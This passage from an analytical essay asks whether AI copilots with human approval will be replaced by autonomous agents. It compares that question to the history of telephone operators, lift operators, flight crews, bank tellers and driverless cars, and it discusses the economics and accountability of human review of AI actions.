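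The pattern across those ten cases fits the framework well, but there are only two or three cases for each of the four combinations, and all come from a single industry with a few expert customers. It is also easier to judge how serious a bottleneck was after someone has removed it. The framework is most useful for prompting people to ask what is holding a new technology back, and less useful for calculating when it will replace the old one.

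### Copilots as hybrids

In the longer history of office work, the incumbent is a person working without AI, and the new technology is the agent. A copilot combines the two, so it is a hybrid, although it is the established product when compared only with agents.

Ocean-going steamers, which carried sails for much of the nineteenth century, are a close parallel. The sails saved coal when the wind was favourable, and they could bring the ship home if the engine failed. As engines became more efficient, they burned less coal, so sails saved less. Then, from the late 1880s, large Atlantic liners had two propellers, each with its own engine, and could keep going on one if the other broke down. Although sails worked as well as they ever had, shipowners soon stopped fitting them to new liners.

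The human part of a copilot similarly doesn't speed up when the model does. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to produce with a copilot, with the model working for 10 minutes and a person for 20. An agent that needs no help takes 10 minutes, so it is three times as fast. If both switch to a model that works ten times as quickly, the copilot version takes 21 minutes and the agent takes one, so the agent is now 21 times as fast.

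The person may still be worth the extra time if they catch mistakes. The average value of having someone check an action is:

value of a check = chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Suppose an agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, each error costs £100 on average, and a clerk catches half of the errors. Each check is then worth £5, so if it takes £2 of the clerk's time, the shop should keep the clerk. If a better model reduces the error rate to 2%, a check is worth only £1 and the shop loses money on it. But the clerk should still check any refund where a mistake would cost more than £200. The shop in this example keeps human approval only for the expensive cases, much as hospitals kept pagers after most other users gave them up.

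The £200 threshold depends heavily on how many errors the clerk catches. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused only about 14% of the dangerous commands. A clerk who caught errors at that rate would be worth paying only where a mistake costs more than about £700.

Like the second propeller, a second AI system that reviews the first one's actions, as Claude Code now has by default, provides a backup that doesn't depend on the older technology. The comparison is imperfect because two engines usually break down for different reasons, while two similar models may make the same mistake. A person who makes different mistakes can therefore be a useful check even if they are worse than the model on average.

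The human part can also improve somewhat. Software can show a reviewer the three figures that matter in a long invoice, or run tests on code before anyone reads it. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, this is room for improvement around the old technology, and it could keep copilots competitive for longer. But most of these tools would help an automated reviewer too.

### What a person supplies that sails did not

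Sails only moved the ship, but a person who approves a refund or signs a contract also supplies authority and accountability. The company has given them the right to commit its money, and somebody can ask them to explain the decision and discipline them if it was careless. A better model doesn't reduce the need for either. A shop might keep a manager's signature on large refunds even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the manager, and then the calculation above is no longer enough to decide the matter. Law and liability determine how often this happens.

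The need for someone to be accountable is probably the best reason to doubt that copilots will disappear as sailing steamers did, but it supports less human involvement than it first seems to. A manager can be accountable for a thousand refunds without looking at any of them, just as managers already answer for the work of junior staff. Companies may therefore keep a named person responsible for the agent, but require approval of each action only where a customer, a court or the company itself insists on it.

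Agents also face limits that have nothing to do with how capable the model is. An agent may lack permission to make payments, or access to the data it needs. For example, a refund agent that can't see the courier's records can't tell whether a kettle arrived broken, while a clerk can phone the courier and ask. The company may also have no good way to check the agent's work without a person redoing it. These are bottlenecks around the new technology in Adner and Kapoor's sense, and a better model does little to remove most of them.

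The framework therefore predicts different outcomes for different kinds of work. A programmer's agent often has access to all the code and can run automatic tests on its changes, so it faces few bottlenecks, and agents should quickly replace copilots wherever the tests are good. An author who wants an essay in their own style also faces few technical obstacles, but may keep finding better ways to work with a copilot because they only discover what they want as they write, so copilots and agents could coexist for a long time in this kind of work.

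Refunds at a shop with disconnected records may belong in the third row of the table. Clerks would keep approving payments for years while the models improved, and the arrangement would look stable. Once the shop connected the courier's records to the agent, the clerks would lose most of their remaining advantage within weeks. Someone who had taken the stable years as evidence that customers want a human decision would not have expected this change.

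Bottlenecks in software can also disappear much faster than those in lithography, where suppliers had to develop new materials. An administrator may need only an afternoon to give an agent permission to make payments. But finding a reliable way to check the agent's decisions can take far longer, especially when errors are discovered only months later, and a company without one has good reason to withhold permission.

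## What happened to human operators when earlier machines matured?

People kept operating lifts, telephone exchanges and metro trains for years after machines could do the work. Those operators were in a similar position to the people who now approve AI systems' actions, so it helps to know how long they stayed and why they left.

The table compares seven well-documented jobs, each of which included work that somebody tried to automate. Famous cases of operators being replaced are the easiest to find, so the table also includes jobs where people stayed. Because the jobs are not a random sample, they can show what held automation back, but not how often operators are replaced in general.

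| Job | When the machine could work alone | When the person left | What delayed the change | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | About 1900 in small buildings, about 1950 in busy offices | Mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s | Coordinating several lifts, passengers' trust | Maintenance, answering emergency calls |
| Telephone operator at AT&T | Invented in 1889, as good as operators by about 1917 | 1919 to 1978 for local calls | A business built around operators, small savings in small towns | Long-distance, information and emergency calls |
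| Metro driver | 1983 in Lille | From 1983 on new lines, by 2012 on Paris Line 1, not yet on many older lines | Open platforms, old signals and trains | Control rooms, help for passengers |
| Airline flight engineer | Mid-1960s on some jets | Mostly from the 1980s | Union contracts, regulation, older aircraft | Two pilots took over the remaining duties |
| Second airline pilot | Not yet demonstrated | Still on board in 2026 | Cross-checking, illness, fatigue | The whole job |
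| Anaesthetist for routine colonoscopies | 2013, for light sedation of healthy adults | Stayed; the maker withdrew the machine in 2016 | Narrow approved use, weak sales | The whole job |
| US bank teller | About 1970, for cash withdrawals | Numbers fell only after the late 2000s | Banks opened more branches | Sales, advice, unusual transactions |

The dates in the second column are the least certain, because a machine can often do the easy version of a job decades before the hard one.

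### Why telephone operators outlasted the automatic switch

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network through its Bell companies, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919. It replaced the last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to explain why this took so long.

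AT&T tested automatic telephone equipment in the early 1900s and found it neither cheaper nor better than operators, partly because manual switching had become fast and dependable. Automatic switches didn't match operators on speed and errors until about 1917, when AT&T began recommending them for local calls in large cities. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, managers also valued operators' flexibility and disliked making customers do the dialling. They used automatic switches only in small markets, as a stopgap until a town had grown enough to justify an operator.

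Even a good switch could not replace operators on its own, because AT&T had designed the rest of its telephone system around them. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. The company also had to replace telephones, print new directories, teach people to dial, and persuade regulators to accept new prices.

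Feigenbaum and Gross show with a simple model why this can block automation completely. Each activity in the company, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on switching. The cost of the activity is:

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (how many of the two tasks a machine does) − β × (1 if both tasks are manual or both automatic, otherwise 0)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of doing them in the same way. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cost is 0.8 when people do both tasks. If the company automates switching alone, the cost rises to 0.85, because it saves 0.15 but loses the benefit of 0.2. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.5.

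These numbers are only an illustration, and the saving would also have to cover the cost of the equipment. But a company could try a machine in one job, correctly conclude that it doesn't pay, and still gain a lot by automating the whole process. So if the trial of an AI agent in one step of a process designed for people is disappointing, that is weak evidence that people will stay in the process.

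After 1919, how soon a town got automatic switching depended mostly on its size. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 and a city with 100,000 has about 5 billion. In a second model, Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, so the city, with 100 times as many subscribers, saves about 10,000 times as much by automating. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7% of those ranked below 500th. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its operators finally left.

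AT&T's monopoly might also have slowed the change from human operators to automatic switching. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, partly because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to make the same change and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither comparison shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

In smaller cities, the number of telephone operators fell by nearly half when the exchange became automatic. Those who stayed handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and were older on average, probably because the remaining calls needed more experience. The telephone companies also hired more clerks and mechanics. A separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation* by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that automation did not reduce employment among later generations of young women, who found clerical and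 service jobs instead. But women who were already operators when their exchange was automated were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

### Lifts and metro trains

By about 1900, passengers in some small buildings could operate push-button lifts themselves. In a busy office block, an operator still had to stop the car level with the floor, close the doors safely and share the calls with other lifts. Manufacturers automated these tasks one at a time. By the late 1920s, some operators only pressed buttons and worked the doors, while the lift stopped and levelled itself. Around 1950, control systems that could coordinate a group of lifts made the operator unnecessary even in large offices.

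Owners had other reasons to switch, including a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers. They also had to reassure passengers without an operator, so they installed doors that reopened on contact, alarm buttons and emergency telephones. Most operators were gone by the end of the 1970s, although a few buildings kept them as a courtesy to visitors.

Metro trains are easier to automate than cars because no other traffic uses the track. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, but a driver in the cab still closes the doors and starts the train. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. The difference comes mostly from station design rather than how well the trains drive. Lille's planners designed the trains and stations together and built doors along the platform edge to keep passengers from falling onto the track.

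Converting an older metro line to driverless trains requires new signals, new trains and usually new platform doors, and the transit agency often has to install them while the line is carrying passengers. Paris did this on Line 1, its oldest, and finished replacing the drivers in 2012. Many older lines elsewhere still have drivers, while planners of new lines can order trains without cabs. A new company that designs its work around AI agents may have a similar advantage over an established one whose procedures are based on a person approving each step.

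Trains that drive themselves may still carry staff. London's Docklands Light Railway has run automatically since 1987 with an attendant on every train, who closes the doors, helps passengers and can drive if the system fails.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

Long-distance airliners once carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. According to Joe Houghton of Airbus's training centre in Miami, the navigator and radio operator left the crew in the 1960s and the flight engineer about two decades later (quoted in Werfelman, 2018).

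The crew did not shrink steadily, however. FAA World (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that after a series of crashes, the government added a flight engineer to the cockpit in 1948 on four-engine airliners that weighed more than 80,000 pounds. Airliners had become much more complicated by then, with 188 items for the pilots to attend to in a DC-3 and 445 in the newer DC-6.

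The rule did not fit the problem well. It left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been involved in most of the crashes, and included the DC-6, whose cockpit had no engineer's station. American Airlines objected that an engineer on the DC-6 would have nothing to do. The regulators answered that a third pair of eyes would be useful anyway.

When jets arrived, the pilots' union and the engineers' union both claimed the third seat. Some airlines avoided a strike by paying for a fourth man, who had no meaningful duties and was soon nicknamed the "featherbird". His presence reflected the unions' bargaining power, so it isn't evidence of whether the aircraft needed him.

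Jets designed for two-person cockpit crews entered US service in the mid-1960s, but airlines sometimes flew them with three. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 and, under union pressure, flew the type with three-person crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

In 1981, a presidential task force settled the argument over whether the new jets needed a third crew member. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two pilots could fly them safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. Supporters of a third crew member had argued that this person added a margin of safety when the workload rose suddenly or a pilot fell ill. Opponents replied that someone with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

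McLucas and colleagues pointed out that two-person jets made 42% of scheduled departures in 1980, a year in which US airlines flew more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. This supports the view that two people were enough, but it can't show that they were as safe as three, because the three-person jets had no fatal accidents either. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which had led the opposition, accepted the verdict, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

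### Could one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, paid for research into whether this would be as safe as having both pilots on duty. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that it would be.

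The main report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), draws on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments in which a pilot worked alone for up to 150 minutes. Much of the difficulty of flying with one pilot comes from losing things that the second pilot does without any special effort. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague in the next seat was incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.

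The second pilot also catches mistakes. One pilot in the simulator chose an unsuitable airport for an emergency diversion and corrected the choice only after reviewing it with the colleague who had been resting. Waking the colleague doesn't solve the problem immediately, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after sleeping. Toilet breaks also require a second pilot, because the pilot flying has to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

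These findings don't prove that flying alone in cruise would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some planned systems, so nobody could test those systems. One experiment also found no effect of recent sleep on how well crews handled an emergency, although it had few participants. The report mainly shows how much a manufacturer has to prove before a regulator will let it remove a pilot who does many small tasks well.

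According to EASA, a future "smart cockpit" would need to reduce the pilot's workload, monitor alertness, detect incapacitation and deal with security threats. Rutten and colleagues add that something at least as effective must replace the second pilot's cross-checks, and that crews need clear rules on what a pilot who has just woken may do. Manufacturers would first have to show that the new technology improves safety on ordinary flights with two pilots.

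EASA has also delayed its decision on reduced-crew operations to 2030, having originally aimed to decide by 2027, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Flying the entire trip with one pilot is further off, and EASA called it "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

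Pilots' unions see this as a victory. In ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), the union's president recalls talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and credits "sustained advocacy" for stopping it. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. Both organisations represent pilots, whose jobs are at stake, but they agree with the regulator's research on the central point.

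Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit for airlines unless regulators also relax the limits on how long crews may work, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

EASA has not ruled out further automation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency's first proposed AI rules cover systems that assist people or work with them. But in June 2026, EASA extended its preparatory work to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

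For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let specially trained pilots fly certain small Cessna Citation jets alone, although the jets normally require two pilots. It restored the two-pilot requirement in September 2026, a decision that affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two.

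The FAA also found falsified records and improper training, and it denied or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers, so bad training could explain part of the difference in accidents. The case still shows that permission to work without a second person can depend on safeguards that weaken over time, and that a regulator may withdraw that permission after decades.

### When the person stayed

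Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored their breathing and blood pressure, checked whether they responded to prompts, and reduced the dose if it detected signs of a problem. A doctor and nurse could use it without an anaesthetist in the room. The FDA, the US medical regulator, approved it in 2013, but Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because too few hospitals bought it.

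American anaesthetists opposed Sedasys, and people often say they defeated it, but the machine could do only part of their job. The FDA had approved it for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, whereas many doctors and patients had come to prefer deeper sedation. An anaesthesia specialist also had to be immediately available, so a hospital could not save the whole cost of having one. Sedasys is good evidence that a cheap machine can fail when it handles only the easy cases, but we can infer little from it about a machine that could handle nearly all of them.

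Bank teller is the best-known example of a job that survived automation. US banks began installing cash machines around 1970, yet the number of tellers grew for decades. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of city branches rose by about 43%. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Some of the new branches opened because the government also relaxed its limits on where banks could open them during those years.

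The tellers who remained spent less time counting out cash and more time selling products and solving problems. Feigenbaum and Gross mention bank tellers as another case where automating one routine task changed how a whole business worked.

Tellers did not keep this advantage. Their number in the United States peaked at about 600,000 in the late 2000s and had fallen to about 350,000 by 2023. Customers had begun to bank online and on their phones, so they visited branches less, and banks closed many of them. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but online banking removed the reason for going to the counter. The 35 years of evidence available in 2005 would therefore have been a poor guide to whether tellers were safe from automation over the next 20.

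### Which skills the new machine needed

The people who stay after a machine arrives often need different skills from those who were there before. The best figures come from when steamers replaced sailing ships. *Technical Change and the Wage Structure During the Second Industrial Revolution* (Chin, Juhn and Thompson, 2004) uses about 149,000 wage records from ocean-going ships registered in Atlantic Canada. The table shows the average crews between 1891 and 1912.

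| | Sailing ship | Steamship |
|---|---|---|
| Total crew | 32 | 35 |
| Able-bodied seamen (skilled sailors) | 23 | 9 |
| Engineers | 0 | 4 |
| Other engine-room workers | 0 | 12 |

Steam hardly changed the size of ships' crews, but it changed who worked in them. Able-bodied seamen had spent years learning to handle ropes and sails. Steamships needed fewer than half as many of these men, and instead hired a few highly trained engineers and a larger group of labourers who carried coal and fed the boilers.

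Pay changed along with skills. Average wages were 43% higher on steamships than on sailing ships, and 26% higher even excluding engineers, the best-paid men in the records. On sailing ships, sail makers' wages fell by about 20% between 1865 and 1905, while cooks, who could do the same job on either kind of ship, earned about the same in 1905 as in 1865.

The seamen who moved to steamships earned about a fifth more than those on sailing ships, probably because each had a wider range of duties and owners chose the better men. But higher pay did not always reflect skill. Boiler-room labourers earned good wages partly because the work was hot, dirty and dangerous. Only about 4,000 of the records come from steamships, so the figures for steam are less certain than those for sail.

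The new jobs on a steamship were running and repairing the machine, but in highly automated systems the remaining person often just watches. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. Automation leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but it also takes away the practice they need to do this well. In a classic experiment, even motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events after about half an hour. Airlines address the loss of practice by having pilots regularly handle simulated failures. Few of the other operators in the table had anything comparable.

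### Did better tools ever save the operator?

Better tools helped operators stay longer. AT&T's manual switchboards had become so good by the early 1900s that the first automatic ones offered no improvement, and self-levelling lifts made operators faster for a couple of decades before the operators became unnecessary. But better tools did not clearly protect operators permanently in any of the seven cases. Tellers lasted because banks opened more branches, and anaesthetists stayed because the machine could do only part of the work.

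The airline cockpit is the strongest candidate for an exception. Autopilots, warning systems and better training have made flying with two pilots extremely safe, so one pilot with a machine would have to meet a very high standard. Better tools have therefore probably protected the second pilot's job so far, but the same kind of progress made the navigator, the radio operator and the flight engineer redundant.

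Two other patterns seem likely to hold beyond this small sample. Operators usually stayed for decades after a machine first did their job somewhere, and a change outside the machine, such as adding letters to telephone dials or doors to train platforms, often finally allowed companies to remove them. People have also lasted longest where they guard against rare but very damaging failures that the machine cannot yet detect. Both patterns could still fail to hold, because the delays may be much shorter for software and airlines may remove the second pilot next.

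Tools that help operators can even speed up the operators' removal, because they produce the evidence that justifies it. EASA wants manufacturers to prove their smart cockpits on flights with two pilots, and a successful trial would become the main argument for flying with one. An AI copilot that proposes refunds for clerks to approve or correct produces similar evidence. After a million refunds, the company has a record of how often clerks changed the proposed amount, which it can use to decide which refunds no longer need a clerk.

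## Did driver assistance lead to driverless cars, or was it bypassed?

Tesla sells car owners a system that drives while they supervise. It uses data from their cars to improve the software and plans to remove the driver once the software no longer needs supervision. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, dropped the idea of sharing the driving between people and software more than a decade ago and designed its cars to run without a driver. Both companies now carry passengers in driverless cars, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, about six years before Tesla had one of significant size.

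### Why Google stopped sharing the driving

In 2012, Google's self-driving car project lent self-driving Lexus cars to Google employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commutes. The volunteers promised in writing to pay full attention, and they knew that a camera was recording them. According to the project's monthly report for October 2015, they liked the system but soon stopped watching the road, and one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

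The report also cited a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car travels about 0.3 miles in that time. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that needed no help from the person inside.

Google did not publish how many volunteers misbehaved, and by 2015 it had its own approach to promote, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general. It is better evidence of why Google changed course. People trusted the 2012 software enough to stop paying attention long before it could safely drive without them.

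Waymo skipped selling driver assistance to the public, but it still used supervised driving. For years, trained employees sat at the wheel of its test cars, ready to take over.

### How far Waymo has got

By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its fleet has 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

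Waymo has also compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as finding 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the difference was larger still for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

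Waymo produced those figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's 82% counts only crashes that injured someone, so the two percentages need not match.

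It is too early to know whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate human drivers would have only about three deaths in 271 million miles. With so few expected deaths, chance could easily hide a real difference or create a false one.

### How far Tesla has got

Tesla calls its assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and can step in, so it is a human-on-the-loop design. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. More than three-quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription.

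Tesla's driverless taxis are much newer. The service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). More than a year later, Bonk (2026) could report only that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervision (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

Driverless mileage has grown quickly since then. The cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor on board by late July and over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of September, the total was nearly two million. In December, Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that it did not make clear whether that included supervised driving. To go from two million to ten million in nine weeks, the total would have had to grow by about 20%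 a week, roughly the same rate as in September. The ten million could therefore all be driverless miles, although Tesla hasn't confirmed it.

Tesla's robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 cars, according to a crowd-sourced count. These include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla has said it may deliver Cybercabs to private customers by the end of 2026, but those customers would not be able to use the cars, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. So Tesla's route has led to driverless taxis, while buyers of its assistance system still have to supervise it. That system has about 1,300 subscriptions for every robotaxi.

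### Is driver assistance safe?

The safety evidence for driver assistance is much weaker than for Waymo's driverless cars. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation studied crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that driver-supervised steering and speed control prevented crashes. These systems were simpler than Tesla's current one.

NHTSA also closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, in 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA did not compare this number with the crashes that Autopilot prevented, so we can't use it to judge whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. But the pattern of crashes suggests that Google was right to worry about inattentive drivers.

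Tesla publishes more favourable figures, in which cars using FSD travel several times as far between major collisions as the average American car. But the average car is older and has fewer safety features, and drivers choose when to use FSD, so the comparison probably overstates FSD's safety.

Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together. Suppose that every 10,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and drivers correct 99% of these mistakes. The supervised cars would crash once every million miles, which is an excellent record, but without drivers they would crash 100 times as often. To judge whether the driver is still necessary, Tesla needs either to measure how often drivers prevent crashes or to test the cars without them.

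Tesla's robotaxis are such a test, but a small one so far. Waymo's analysis implies that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about eight injury crashes in the two million driverless miles Tesla had reported by the end of September, and could easily have had five or ten by chance.

### The people who remain

Removing the driver leaves several other jobs, which involve different amounts of control over the car.

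| Person | What they do | Do they control the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Answers the car's questions or suggests a path | No, the software still drives |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over a video link | Yes |
| Fleet supervisor | Decides where and when the cars may run | Not individually, but can withdraw them |
| Roadside worker | Reaches a stuck car and frees, drives or tows it | Sometimes |

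Waymo relies mainly on remote assistants. In a 2024 blog post, it compared them to a friend the car can phone. For example, when a car meets an unusual arrangement of cones, its software may send an assistant a question about whether the road is closed. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers, and the software uses the answer along with its sensor data.

Assisting cars remotely takes far fewer people than driving them remotely. A remote driver can control only one car at a time and needs a video link that never lags or fails. A remote assistant can help one car and move on to the next, and a delay of a few seconds usually does little harm because the car can wait.

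In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Cruise, a rival that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These ratios leave out roadside workers, cleaners and managers, so they understate the number of people a driverless fleet needs.

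A ratio like Waymo's works only if the cars need help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars needs a minute of help every hour, 50 assistants are busy on average, so 70 can cope. But if a tenth of the cars send requests at once, those 70 people have 300 to answer. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for an assistant to confirm first. The requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

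### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars, which it called an "imminent hazard", from all California freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

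Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, including one in which seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo wrote in its June recall notice that the software could miss a work zone, or prioritize another hazard, and keep driving at freeway speed. Waymo changed the software and its operating rules, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that freeway rides resumed in late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

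Remote assistants could do little about this kind of mistake, because a car that doesn't detect the closure has nothing to trigger a request for help. Similarly, a refund assistant has nothing to trigger a referral when a fraudulent claim looks routine.

The cars also share the same software, so several can make the same mistake in the same place. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, but each misreads the signs independently.

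Waymo issued a second recall in November after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, but it had still not found a remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update that was supposed to prevent it.

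In all these situations, people had temporarily changed the normal rules of the road. A closed lane looks much like an open one except for the cones, and a green light doesn't mean go when an officer is holding up a hand. These situations are rare in the data but common enough across a large fleet to cause regular trouble.

Because its driverless cars are banned from California freeways, Waymo now tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Before the driverless cars can return, Waymo must give the California DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

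The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's good safety record, because a system can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be too dangerous in one type of place. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so most of its 271 million miles were probably on city streets.

### Which route worked better?

Tesla's approach has clear commercial advantages. Its customers pay for the software while it is still imperfect, and they use it in far more places than a taxi company could reach by opening one city at a time. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis took about 18 months.

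That comparison leaves out Tesla's earlier decade of work on driver assistance. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015 and had driverless taxis about eleven years later, by 2026. Google's project also took about eleven years, from its start in 2009 to the opening of its driverless service in 2020. Selling assistance first may have made the work easier to pay for, but it doesn't seem to have made it faster.

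Starting with driver assistance may also have limited Tesla's choice of hardware. A car for private buyers has to be affordable, which favours cameras over more expensive sensors, while a taxi that earns money all day can cover the cost of both. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone "aren't enough". Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, and Tesla's robotaxis may yet disprove it. For now, the evidence for Waymo's approach is stronger, because only Waymo has driven enough driverless miles to support a firm comparison with human drivers.

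### How far does this apply to office work?

The most successful driverless car company stopped developing a system for the public that shared the driving with a person, and started again with a different goal. This is a reason not to assume that a good assistant will gradually become a good agent. A company designing AI agents could also start again, so slow progress in copilots would not necessarily mean that agents were far away.

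The growth of FSD also shows that an assistance product can keep growing while driverless cars improve. But car owners supervise for free because they are in the car anyway, while a taxi company has to pay its drivers. This is probably one reason taxis went driverless before private cars. A clerk who approves refunds is more like a taxi driver, because the shop saves wages by removing the clerk, while an author who uses a copilot to write an essay is more like a car owner.

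Office work usually allows more time for human judgment than driving does. A shop can hold a refund for an hour while a clerk reviews it, but a car at 65 mph can't wait 17 seconds for its driver to take over. Google's reason for abandoning shared driving therefore applies less strongly to offices, although clerks can also stop paying attention.

Offices also lack much of the data that let researchers check Waymo's record. Police reports and insurance claims record many crashes, and researchers can compare them with millions of miles of human driving. Most companies don't know how often their clerks make mistakes, so they would struggle to prove that an agent was safer. They may also face less pressure to prove it, since a wrongly refused refund disrupts the public less than a car blocking a freeway, and most companies can give an agent more authority without asking a regulator.

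## Does a person still improve the result when the AI is better alone?

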